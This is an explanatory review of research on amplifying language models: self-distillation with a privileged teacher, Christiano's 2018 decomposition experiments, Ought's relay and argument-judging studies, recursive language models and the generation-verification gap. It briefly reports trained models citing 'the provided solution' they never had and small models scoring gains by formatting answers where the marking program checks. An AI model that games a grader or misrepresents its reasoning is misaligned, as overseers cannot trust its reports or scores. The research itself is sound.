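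| Before training | – | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | Rewrite as 8¹⁰⁰³, 9¹⁰⁰³ and 5¹⁰⁰³, then compare the bases | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | Use the power-of-a-power rule to get a common exponent | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| General framing | Find a common form in which only one thing varies | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Problem category | Ordering exponential terms | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
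| Answer only | The correct option | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The two larger models did best with a hint that left out the working, while the smallest did best with the full solution. Tian and colleagues suggest that a small model may be unable to turn a sparse hint into a method. The differences between contexts are small, and the table inflates the scores of all the trained models because it takes the best of eight checkpoints for each competition, while the original models were each tested once. At the last checkpoint, Qwen3-4B scored 60.9% after training with full solutions, hardly more than before training, and 62.6% with either strategies or categories. When the runs for framings and categories were repeated, both scored slightly higher on average than full solutions at the two larger sizes.

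Ichihara and colleagues went further and gave the teacher a solution to a different problem, with a note that it was not a hint. Qwen3-8B without thinking averaged 20.4% before training, 31.1% after training with the right solutions and 41.4% after training with the unrelated ones. A single algebra example, used for every problem, also worked for Qwen3-4B, even when its solution contained an error that changed the answer. The content still mattered, since physics examples left the model below its starting point and a worked solution to 1 + 1 cut its AIME 2024 score from 23.2% to 5.2%. Training seems to benefit more from how a substantial piece of mathematics changes the teacher's predictions than from any facts about the problem at hand.

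Both studies therefore found that the teacher does not need the solution to the student's problem and can teach better without it. Their results differ on giving the teacher only the answer. Tian and colleagues found this nearly as useful as giving it the full solution at the two larger model sizes, but in the study by Ichihara and colleagues it left Qwen3-4B worse than before training.

The teachers' settings may explain this. Tian and colleagues had the teacher score in thinking mode while the student wrote without thinking. Ichihara and colleagues turned thinking off for both teacher and student with Qwen3-4B, but with Qwen3-1.7B they turned it off only for the student. The bare answer did help Qwen3-1.7B, but a teacher with no extra context helped it just as much, raising its average from 36.9% to 41.0%, compared with 40.5% when the teacher had the full solution. Part of the reported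 gain may therefore come from pairing a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student.

Neither study supports the idea that better contexts work simply by encouraging backtracking. Tian and colleagues found that students trained with an intermediate hint backtracked more than students trained with full solutions in the smallest model, but less in the two larger ones.

### Repairing the training signal

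Developers can avoid much of the problem by training on answers written without thinking, or by giving the teacher only a short hint. Kaur and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used short hints to train its model Composer 2.5. But without long traces, developers lose detailed guidance on the reasoning that the next round would need, so other researchers have tried to make the teacher safer.

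Peng and colleagues mix the teacher's probabilities with those of the original model, which has no solution in its prompt:

target = U × original model + (1 − U) × teacher

The weight U rises where the student is uncertain and the teacher assigns the student's chosen token a much lower probability than the student does. The original model's behavior therefore has more influence where reconsideration is likely, and the teacher's corrections apply in full elsewhere. This weighting improved average accuracy by up to 4.1 points over standard self-distillation.

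Chen and colleagues changed the teacher's internal activations instead. Besides the loss of reconsideration, they found that students began to justify steps by citing a solution they did not have. After standard self-distillation, 66.7% of Qwen3-4B's answers contained phrases such as "the provided solution", up from 13.6%. To counter both problems, they measured how the model's activations change when it cites a solution and how they change when it reconsiders a step. During training, they subtracted the first change from the teacher's activations and added the second, leaving the student's activations alone.

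| Model | Before training | Standard self-distillation | With the adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 63.9 | 60.6 | 63.3 |

The adjustment repaired the damage but did little more. With only four answers per problem, a lead of one or two points over the original model is weak evidence of improvement. Instructing the teacher to double-check its work and not mention the solution produced a worse student than the standard prompt did.

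### Testing whether another round can help

A developer can look for this kind of damage by comparing the old and new models at several token limits, up to the longest that the next amplification will use. The new model should be more accurate at both short and long limits. If its accuracy stops rising as the limit increases while the old model's keeps rising, the training has probably made its reasoning shorter but weakened its ability to deliberate.

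The variety of the model's rollouts needs a separate test, because amplification often works by finding and spreading a rare correct answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose training raises p from 50% to 70% on one problem and lowers it from 1% to 0.1% on another. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 35.1%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the expected share solved falls from 82% to 55%, because the model was already almost certain to solve the first problem, and its chance of solving the second drops from 63% to about 10%.

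Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, found this pattern with teachers that had no privileged context. In one case, training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 7.8 points with a single attempt but lowered it by 16.7 points with 1,024 attempts. Such reversals occurred in 22 of 32 comparisons on mathematics and none of the 32 on programming and factual questions. They also proved that a reversal can happen even when the teacher is more accurate than the student on every problem.

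Some methods preserve more variety. In *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026), one such method beat standard on-policy distillation on AIME by about two points with a single attempt and by four to five points with 8 to 16 attempts.

A model can give many different wrong answers, so counting distinct answers is not enough. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, the student of the larger teacher with the solution gave more distinct answers per problem than the ordinary teacher's student (6.7 against 6.0), but it did not solve more of the 90 problems at least once (61 against 62). Among the five self-distilled models, the number of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell by one to four, too small a drop to establish a loss of coverage.

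The most direct test is to amplify both models the same way, with the same budget, and compare the results. Ichihara and colleagues report enough data to do this for a majority vote among 12 answers. The table averages their results over the three competitions. Qwen3-1.7B used thinking in these tests and Qwen3-8B did not.

| Model | Teacher's context in training | One answer | Vote among 12 | Gain from voting, in points |
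|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Before training | 36.9 | 48.9 | 12 |
| | Solution to the same problem | 40.5 | 48.1 | 8 |
| | Solution to another problem | 41.2 | 51.1 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 20.4 | 28.9 | 8 |
| | Solution to the same problem | 31.1 | 40.6 | 9 |
| | Solution to another problem | 41.4 | 51.7 | 10 |

Training with solutions to the same problems made Qwen3-1.7B more accurate when it answered once, but not when it voted over several answers. If the next round used the vote as its teacher, that teacher would be no better than before training. Qwen3-8B improved on both measures, so another round would start from a stronger teacher. The gain from voting normally shrinks somewhat as direct answers improve, so the score with voting is more useful to track than the gain.

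A developer also has to decide when to stop training within a round. With solutions to other problems as context, Qwen3-1.7B scored 55.4% on AIME 2024 after 100 updates and 51.4% after 400. The vote fell from 70.0% to 64.2% over the same period, while the share of problems solved at least once in 12 attempts rose from 75.8% to 79.2%. The model still produced correct answers, but the vote selected them less often. An amplification procedure with a reliable verifier could have used them.

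## What did tests of splitting tasks into parts find?

Most of the language-model procedures described so far work on a whole problem and revise the answer. Christiano's original proposal instead relies on decomposition, or splitting a question into subquestions. This requires finding useful subquestions and answering them reliably enough to combine the answers. Researchers have tested decomposition with toy algorithms, with people, and more recently with language models that determine how to split a task.

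### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained a model, A, on five tasks that ordinary algorithms can solve, without giving it the correct answers to the full questions. In each task, A answers questions about a set of facts, such as the links in a network. The table shows simplified versions of the splits for the last two tasks.

| Task | Example question | Split | Decomposition queries |
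|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications of a permutation? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, defined from two earlier variables? | Look up the definition and evaluate both variables | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all strings that match `0**1**`? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
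| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y? | Find the first step, ask for the remaining distance and add one | 24,000 |

A hand-written program did the person's part, so the experiments test whether the training works when good splits are available. They provide no evidence on whether people can split real tasks. OpenAI said it didn't use people because that would introduce complications, but that it planned to use them later.

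Permutation powering is the easiest task to follow. A permutation σ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set. Suppose there are eight items and σ moves them around the cycle 1 → 5 → 3 → 8 → 2 → 6 → 4 → 7 → 1. The question is where item 1 ends up after 13 applications. The program has two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, applying σ 13 times is the same as applying its sixth power twice and then σ once. The program queries A for the sixth power starting from 1, and A returns 4. It queries A for the sixth power starting from 4, and A returns 2. It then looks up σ(2) in the given facts and gets 6. A is trained to return 6 directly when given the original question.

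A learned to compute sixth powers in the same way, from two third powers, and third powers from three lookups. Only the lookups are certain to be correct. Each training example splits a question only once, because A already answers the subquestions directly. Splitting every question all the way down would be inefficient for all five tasks.

The shortest-path program queries A for the first step of the route, gets an alternative by querying A again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever step A estimates to be closer to the destination. A's routes can therefore improve by trial and error without anyone supplying the right one. The program also passes A the same question it received. In HCH this could repeat forever, but here A answers immediately, even if the answer is bad.

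### Training without correct answers

Four processes ran in parallel:

1. The program answered sampled questions with A's help, and the researchers recorded every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. A second model, the imitator, trained on these records to predict the program's subquestions and final answers.
3. The imitator took the program's place and answered many more questions with A's help.
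4. A trained on the answers from the third process.

The imitator has to keep learning because A's subanswers change as A improves, and the imitator must predict how the program would respond to the new ones.

Each task has a size, such as the number of items in the permutation. The maximum size started at 8 and increased, up to 64, whenever A reproduced at least 85% of its training answers. Half of the questions were at the current maximum size and most of the rest were smaller. A model trained on correct answers instead of by amplification also needed this gradual increase in difficulty to learn in a reasonable time.

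A learns from a team that includes A, so a bad update to A could spoil its future training data. To reduce this risk, the researchers gave the team a version of A whose parameters were a running average over about 1,000 batches, instead of the latest version. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable. The program also returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

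A learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program that did the splitting. A still trained on a very large number of answers, but the imitator and A produced them. If a person had done the splitting, the saving would have made an impossible amount of work feasible, though still large.

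Amplification took about twice as much compute per question. Each answer took three to ten calls to both A and the imitator, but A then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the data and training on it took similar amounts of time.

The number of queries is low because these splits are simple. An imitator can learn to halve a number from a few thousand examples, but learning how a person would split a question about transit policy would take many more, and would probably require starting from a capable language model. The researchers could also choose training questions that included every subquestion the program might ask. For a real task, someone would have to construct such a set.

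### How errors build up

Splitting a question makes its answer depend on several others, so small errors can add up. Suppose that every question needs two correct subanswers from the level below, and that A learns to reproduce a correct combined answer with probability f. At the first level, lookups supply everything the program needs. If aₙ is A's accuracy at level n, then

a₁ = f and aₙ₊₁ = f × aₙ²

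which gives aₙ = f^(2ⁿ − 1). With f = 0.99, accuracy falls to 97% at the second level, 93% at the third, 86% at the fourth and 0.99³¹, or about 73%, at the fifth. At ten levels, only about one answer in 30,000 would be right. Raising f to 0.999 keeps the fifth level at 97%.

This calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from the experiments. It assumes that errors are independent and that one wrong subanswer always makes the result wrong. If A's mistakes cluster on a few difficult questions, more of the other answers are correct than the formula predicts.

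Permutation powering up to the 63rd power has five levels, and the measured accuracies show a loss at each one. A was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate at each level than A was at the level below. But f was not fixed. The team soon became almost perfectly accurate on squares and cubes, which it could compute without A's help, and A could keep practising them. The team then had better subanswers to use for higher powers. In these experiments, continued training limited the build-up of errors, and the tasks made this easier because every question had an exact answer that followed a simple rule.

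### Programming in relays

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested whether people could solve problems by passing work along a chain. A programmer spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then handed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the work. A programmer working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a typical problem. One of the simpler problems was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

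The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. Many relays therefore stopped before using as much time as one person might have needed, and volunteers spent part of each turn reading. Ought did not rigorously compare the relays with people working alone, so the four successes are not a good estimate of what relays can achieve.

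The records of individual relays are more informative. One chain of 41 players made a lot of progress but never found a one-line bug that had been in the code for many turns. Another chain's answer was off by only a hundred-millionth, so the problem did not count as solved. Some players opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spent their full ten minutes reading them.

Relays went better when someone left a self-contained task. For example, one player found that the program needed a fast test for prime numbers, and a later player could write one in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. Players also began to label their notes so that others would know what to skip. These habits developed during the experiment, so a group that started with them might have done better.

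### Judging arguments one step at a time

Checking an argument that has been split into parts might be easier than producing one. Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim with supporting quotations, sometimes organised under subclaims. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

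Each judge saw only one step. A judge might decide whether some quotations supported a subclaim, or whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and one step rated as weak was enough to reject the claim. Ought hoped that the argument for a false claim, even one that looked convincing as a whole, would contain at least one step that a judge could recognise as bad.

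| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method rejected almost all false claims but also rejected most true ones. These results make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments separately for each row, after seeing the data. With two other rules, accuracy in the last row was 59% and 55%, while rejecting every claim would have given 51%. The difference between the second and third rows may be due to chance. The choice of rule mattered because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

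One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. Someone who had read the whole review would have known this from several remarks spread across it, including that one of the group had graduated from college, but no short quotation made it clear.

The conclusion of another argument was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but not that the reviewer was glad because of the politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so could not point out the gap.

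Under one rule, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases the judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. Ought suggested letting critics explain their objections in words and dividing arguments into smaller steps. Explanations would probably help with gaps like the one in the China example, but smaller steps could make it even harder to grasp a meaning that depends on the whole text.

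### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by a team at OpenAI that included Christiano, combined splitting a task into parts with training on human judgments. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. Because each piece was short, they could do this quickly without having read the book.

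This went further than the 2018 experiments because people supplied the training signal and the text was real. But nobody had to find good subquestions, because the procedure divided each book into consecutive sections.

The summaries were usually sensible and included important events, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people. Many left out important details or missed the broader context. The method makes such omissions likely. For example, a person summarising chapter three who does not know that a minor character will turn out to be the murderer may leave that character out, and no later step can restore the information. The final summary can therefore be poor even if people check that each summary fits the text it was based on.

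### Do hard problems split cleanly?

These failures support critics' broader objection that people are bad at splitting intellectual work. The critics point to ordinary companies, which have strong financial reasons to do it well yet lose a lot of time to explanations, misunderstandings and badly chosen divisions of labour. They argue that a business owner who understands contract law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer who have to explain their needs and knowledge to each other.

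The reason, on this view, is that the parts of a hard problem affect each other in ways nobody can foresee when dividing it. When engineers design a device, the best fix for a laser problem may be a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem may be to notice that the customer needs something else. A specialist who sees only the laser or only the chip will not find these solutions. Ten engineers who talk constantly can design something that one engineer could not, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each might fail completely.

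In a large tree, a false but alarming message may also travel further up than a correct but dull one, because each person passes on the messages that seem most important. This could happen even if everyone is honest.

Supporters of the approach reply that a company is a poor model for copies of one system. Copies have no office politics, and once they have worked out a good way of dividing tasks, they can all use it without extra effort. Critics answer that competing interests are only part of the difficulty, because people who trust each other still have to find out what others know and need. In one shared house during the Covid pandemic, residents spent hours every week negotiating rules about risk until they agreed on a fixed charge for each unit of infection risk. They had already been honest with each other, but with the charge they no longer had to work out how much each risk would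 burden everyone.

Another reply is that even an inefficient split can be good enough for training. Once a model has learned to answer a question directly, it no longer has to split the question, so in later rounds a single copy can consider more of the problem at once. Christiano and colleagues considered this important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. The objection remains, however, because the first good answers to a new kind of question still have to come from a split that works or from some other form of amplification.

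The relay experiment does little to settle the dispute, because its result was roughly what both sides expected. One researcher who was hopeful about splitting tasks had predicted that ten-minute turns would work badly, with a slowdown of more than fiftyfold on one problem, but was more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

Both sides also accept that some work splits well, as production lines show, but they disagree about how much work does. A company can give work that splits badly to one person, but a method for supervising AI on questions nobody can answer alone needs a workable way to split nearly all of them. If nobody can split or solve one essential part of a question, the whole answer may be wrong.

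### Models that choose their own splits

Language models make larger tests possible, because a model can call itself thousands of times and researchers don't have to recruit participants. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long prompt as a variable in a programming session instead of giving it to the model directly. The model receives the text's length and its opening, then writes code to search the text, divide it and call a language model on the parts. The results go into further variables. This resembles Christiano's shared-memory design, in which the leader received only an observation's location in memory.

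Because the calls are inside code, the model can write a loop that sends each of 5,000 lines to a separate call. An ordinary assistant that delegates tasks has to write out each request, which limits how many it can make.

The maximum depth determines which calls can split the work again. At depth 0, the model can write code but not call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths the models it calls can also write code and make their own calls. Zhang and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5, whose calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table gives scores in percent.

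| Model | Setting | Questions about code | Research over 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Finding pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Whole prompt at once | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| | Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| | Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| | Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| | Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Whole prompt at once | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
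| | Depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| | Depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| | Depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| | Depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the improvement comes from keeping the text outside the model, not from splitting the task. The research documents contain between 6 and 11 million tokens, which exceeds both models' context windows, so a model alone scores zero and any method of searching the documents improves on that. GPT-5 scored 88% at depth 0. A standard coding agent that could read the documents from a file scored 94%, more than GPT-5 reached at any depth.

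Splitting matters more when the answer depends on nearly every line. In the counting task, OOLONG, the model has to classify many questions by the kind of thing each asks about, then compare or count the kinds. Without calls to other models, the code can only look for keywords, and GPT-5 did worse than when it read everything at once. With calls, GPT-5 scored at least 56%. Greater depth clearly helped GPT-5 with pairs of entries, although that test has only 20 questions.

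Splitting tasks into more levels often made Qwen3-Coder perform worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in its code, which do more damage when the models it calls also write code. It also tended to split tasks too much, making thousands of calls for basic ones until the researchers added a warning to its prompt.

### Finding the right split

A second experiment measured how much performance depends on how a problem is split. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of long problems made up of subproblems that depend on each other. They ran it in the ordinary way, as a recursive model that chose its own splits, and as a recursive model with hints about how to divide the problems.

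| Setting | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive, own splits | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

When the model chose its own splits, it lost most of its ability in mathematics and computer science. With the hints, it drew up a graph of the subproblems, solved them in order, and regained that ability plus a little more. The model was therefore much better at solving the parts than at choosing them. This supports Christiano's idea of having a person choose the subquestions, at least when that person understands how the parts of the problem fit together, as the experimenters did here.

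The large gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret. A model that can run code can write a program to search through possible moves, which would help even if it never split the problem. The experiment did not include a version with code but no calls.

Examples of good splits also helped on OOLONG, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. GPT-5 could often recover from a bad first split, but the quality of that split still had a large effect on the final result.

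### When another level makes things worse

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small reproduction, found that both levels of recursion could do harm. It used 20 questions per condition and ran each condition once.

| Task | Model | Ordinary model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one hidden item | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
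| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% is weak evidence that recursion helps, because the ordinary model had often found the right answer but written a long explanation instead of using the required format. Kimi K2's fall from 86.6% to 60.0% is better evidence of recursion's effect, though some of its recursive answers also failed on format, including one that gave code to print the answer instead of the answer itself.

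The texts in this test were at most 65,536 tokens long, about half the length of those in the original OOLONG test. Kimi K2 could handle them whole, so splitting them mostly added opportunities for mistakes. In one failure at depth 2, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text, but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training. The average time for this simple task rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

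With so few questions, the differences between depth 1 and depth 2 could be due to chance. But together with the Qwen3-Coder results, they suggest that a model should have the option to answer easy questions directly instead of splitting them. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the program never had to make this choice because its rules determined when to split.

### Training models to split tasks

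A model can also learn to split tasks from another model's examples. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,250 attempts by Qwen3-Coder at reading tasks, discarded those that scored zero or took only one step, and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 of the rest. They trained it only to write the code and make the calls, reasoning that answering a subquestion takes little more than ordinary reasoning ability. The imitator in the 2018 experiments had the same role.

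Across the four tests in the main comparison, the trained model improved by a median of 28% over the original Qwen3-8B used in the same way, and it ran more than three times as fast. The training tasks came from a different benchmark, so the model had learned something general about splitting tasks. However, some of the gain came from cleaning the data. The teacher had misused the command for giving a final answer in 16% of its turns, and the researchers used a program to correct such mistakes before training.

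Other researchers train models to split their reasoning without using code. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model writes a special token to open a subproblem. A fresh copy of the model sees only that subproblem and returns only its answer. To find the last digit of (2 × 2)² + 1, for example, one copy might receive 2 × 2 and return 4. Another would receive the task of finding the last digit of 4² and return 6, and the original would add 1 and answer 7.

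Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared a recursive model with one that used ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model sees all its earlier steps. Both learned from the same worked examples. On new problems like those in training, the recursive model needed fewer examples to become accurate, but the ordinary model caught up with more examples. On problems only modestly longer than those in training, the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones.

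A standard result in learning theory helps to explain the first finding. Take the shortest rule that fits all n training examples, and suppose it needs k bits to describe. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new problems from the same source is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With k = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.7%. Yang and colleagues prove that a model that sees everything can imitate the recursive one with only a constant factor more parameters. If that increase doubled k, the limit would still be 1.4%, so hiding the surrounding text helps little on familiar kinds of problems.

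The formula does not apply to problems from a different source than the training examples. On those problems, the shortest rule may be a shortcut that happened to work during training. For instance, if an inner result always equalled the final answer in the examples, the model may have learned to output that result instead of finishing the calculation. A copy of the model cannot learn this kind of shortcut if it cannot see the inner steps of other subproblems.

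Yang and colleagues also prove that a model can be perfectly accurate on complete chains of reasoning and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone. A developer planning another round of amplification would therefore also need to test the model on isolated subproblems, because that is how the next team would use it.

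## How far can repeated rounds raise a model's ability?

Bad splits and accumulated errors can stop the loop early, but there may also be a limit to the ability it can reach even if every round works as intended. Christiano raised this possibility in 2016 and stated it formally for an unlimited number of rounds with a person in charge. Language models that learn from their own output seem to reach a limit much sooner, because they improve only while they can judge answers better than they produce them.

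### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano's definition starts from a class 𝒜 of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. It also needs an ordering. A ⪰ B means that we would be at least as happy with policy A as with policy B in any situation likely to arise. A policy C is then reachable from A if one of two things holds:

- Amp(A) ⪰ C, so that a single amplification of A is at least as good as C;
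- some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

C is reachable from A if a chain of policies leads from A to C, with each policy no better than the amplification of the one before. Every policy in the chain must belong to 𝒜, which is why distillation is needed. A team that takes a day to answer a question is too slow to qualify, but a network trained on the team's answers can qualify. The chain can start from a policy that outputs nothing, whose first amplification is just a person working alone. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from that starting point.

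An obstruction is a way of dividing the policies in 𝒜 into two groups, 𝓛 and 𝓗, so that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces anything as good as a policy in 𝓗. A loop that starts in 𝓛 stays there, however many rounds it runs. Whenever a policy is unreachable, some obstruction explains why. Christiano wanted researchers to work toward both an amplification procedure that reaches everything up to some boundary and a proof that nothing can cross it.

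Readers of the proposal found problems with these definitions. A chain may step down to a worse policy because that policy amplifies better, but nobody knows how to find such a policy. The ordering is also so strict that a new model that is better at chemistry but slightly worse at contract law counts as neither better nor worse than the old one. Comparing average performance would avoid this problem but would give a weaker guarantee.

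### The fixed point

Let H stand for what a person does when answering a question with every available tool except the model. Amplifying the empty policy gives a procedure that uses only H. Amplifying the result gives a procedure that uses H and the first procedure, but since the first procedure consists only of calls to H, so does the second. The same substitution works after any number of rounds. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence approaches a fixed point Ω, which further amplification leaves unchanged:

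Amp(Ω) = Ω

Christiano notes that Ω closely resembles HCH. No computer could run it, but it has a short description in terms of H.

On this account, distillation makes the rounds practical to run but adds no ability of its own. The loop can therefore never do more than an unlimited number of copies of the person could do together under the procedure's rules for dividing work. The account simplifies in two ways that matter for language models. It assumes the model starts with no knowledge, whereas a language model starts with knowledge that any one person lacks. It also leaves out the possibility that a student does better than its teacher, as Llama did on several tasks after System 2 distillation. A realistic Ω would therefore have to include the starting model as well as the person.

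### What thought cannot recover

Christiano constructed an obstruction that cleverness cannot overcome. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every sequence of bits, and the only way to find the value for a sequence is to read it to the person, one bit per second, and ask. Suppose also that the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, so N is 86,400 for a procedure that lasts a day.

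Copies of the person can together work out f for any sequence of up to 86,400 bits. No copy has time to hear all of a longer sequence, and splitting it doesn't help, because f is random and its values for the parts give no information about its value for the whole. A model trained on the team's answers therefore learns nothing about f for longer sequences, and the next team does no better.

How much this matters depends on what f represents. If f is only noise, losing it does no harm. Christiano thought the loss was tolerable if f contains details of a person's values that take longer than a day to discover, because a system could act cautiously and keep people in control until it had learned more. The loss is more serious if f holds information about how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it may lose out to one that got it some other way.

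The relativity textbook is a different kind of problem. Copies of H, who have never learned calculus and have one day each, must together write a very good book on general relativity. They have all the evidence the task strictly requires, since people can work through the mathematics by reasoning. But perhaps no sequence of lessons could make one person understand the theory within a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many people, who would still need to write individual sentences that convey the theory correctly.

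Christiano thought the most interesting obstruction was concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand, and suggested studying it with groups of people who each think for an hour. Mathematical proof gives some reason for hope, since it reduces a hard problem to a long series of easily checked steps. But someone has to find the proof first, and writing a good textbook also requires judging which explanation a reader will follow.

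### The generation-verification gap

A language model that trains on its own answers has no person at the centre to supply corrections. It can still improve if it can tell which of its answers are good. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well models do this. Their procedure samples 128 answers to each question, has a model grade them, and keeps those with high grades. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that this selection produces:

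gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here model f writes the answers, model g grades them, and J is average accuracy. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 70% of those it keeps after grading are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points.

The same 10 points would be impossible for a model that was already 95% accurate, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For each question, they divide the improvement by the room left for improvement:

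relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

In the example, this is 10/40, or 25%. They then average over the questions.

The gap limits what the next model can gain from training on the selected answers. If training loses at most ε of the filtered accuracy, then

J(fₜ₊₁) − J(fₜ) ≥ gap(fₜ, fₜ) − ε

Anthony and colleagues identified essentially the same two quantities in Hex: how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and how much of that advantage the apprentice learns.

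On mathematics problems, the smallest models solved some of the problems but had no useful gap under nearly all grading methods. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training computation when the grader reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10. With the other model held fixed, a stronger grader widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, because the stronger writer's mistakes were harder to spot. So as a writer improves, the gap it learns from shrinks unless the grader improves too.

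Results on two other tasks were less expected. The table shows these results for three sizes of Qwen2, an open model family from 2024, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Measure | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Accuracy | 13.87 | 29.09 | 41.45 |
| | Gap | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Sudoku, four by four | Accuracy | 0.62 | 2.09 | 8.82 |
| | Gap | 0.04 | −0.07 | 16.99 |

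For trivia, the gap stayed near zero at every model size. If a model never learned who won a certain election, it is no better at recognising the right name than at producing it. As in the hidden function example, though in a milder form, the missing information has to come from outside the model.

Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models benefited from selection. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models had seen plenty of worked mathematics being checked during pre-training but few sudoku grids, and could not reason well enough to check the grids without such examples. A check that is easy in theory therefore helps only if the model can carry it out. The 72B model could, and selection raised its accuracy from about 9% to 26%.

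### Why the rounds run out

Song and colleagues then ran the loop on school mathematics problems, using four sizes of the older Qwen1.5. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for the 72B model as for the 7B. Part of the apparent progress in the first round was only better formatting. The two smaller models gained more than their gap allowed because they had learned to write the answer in the place the marking program checked.

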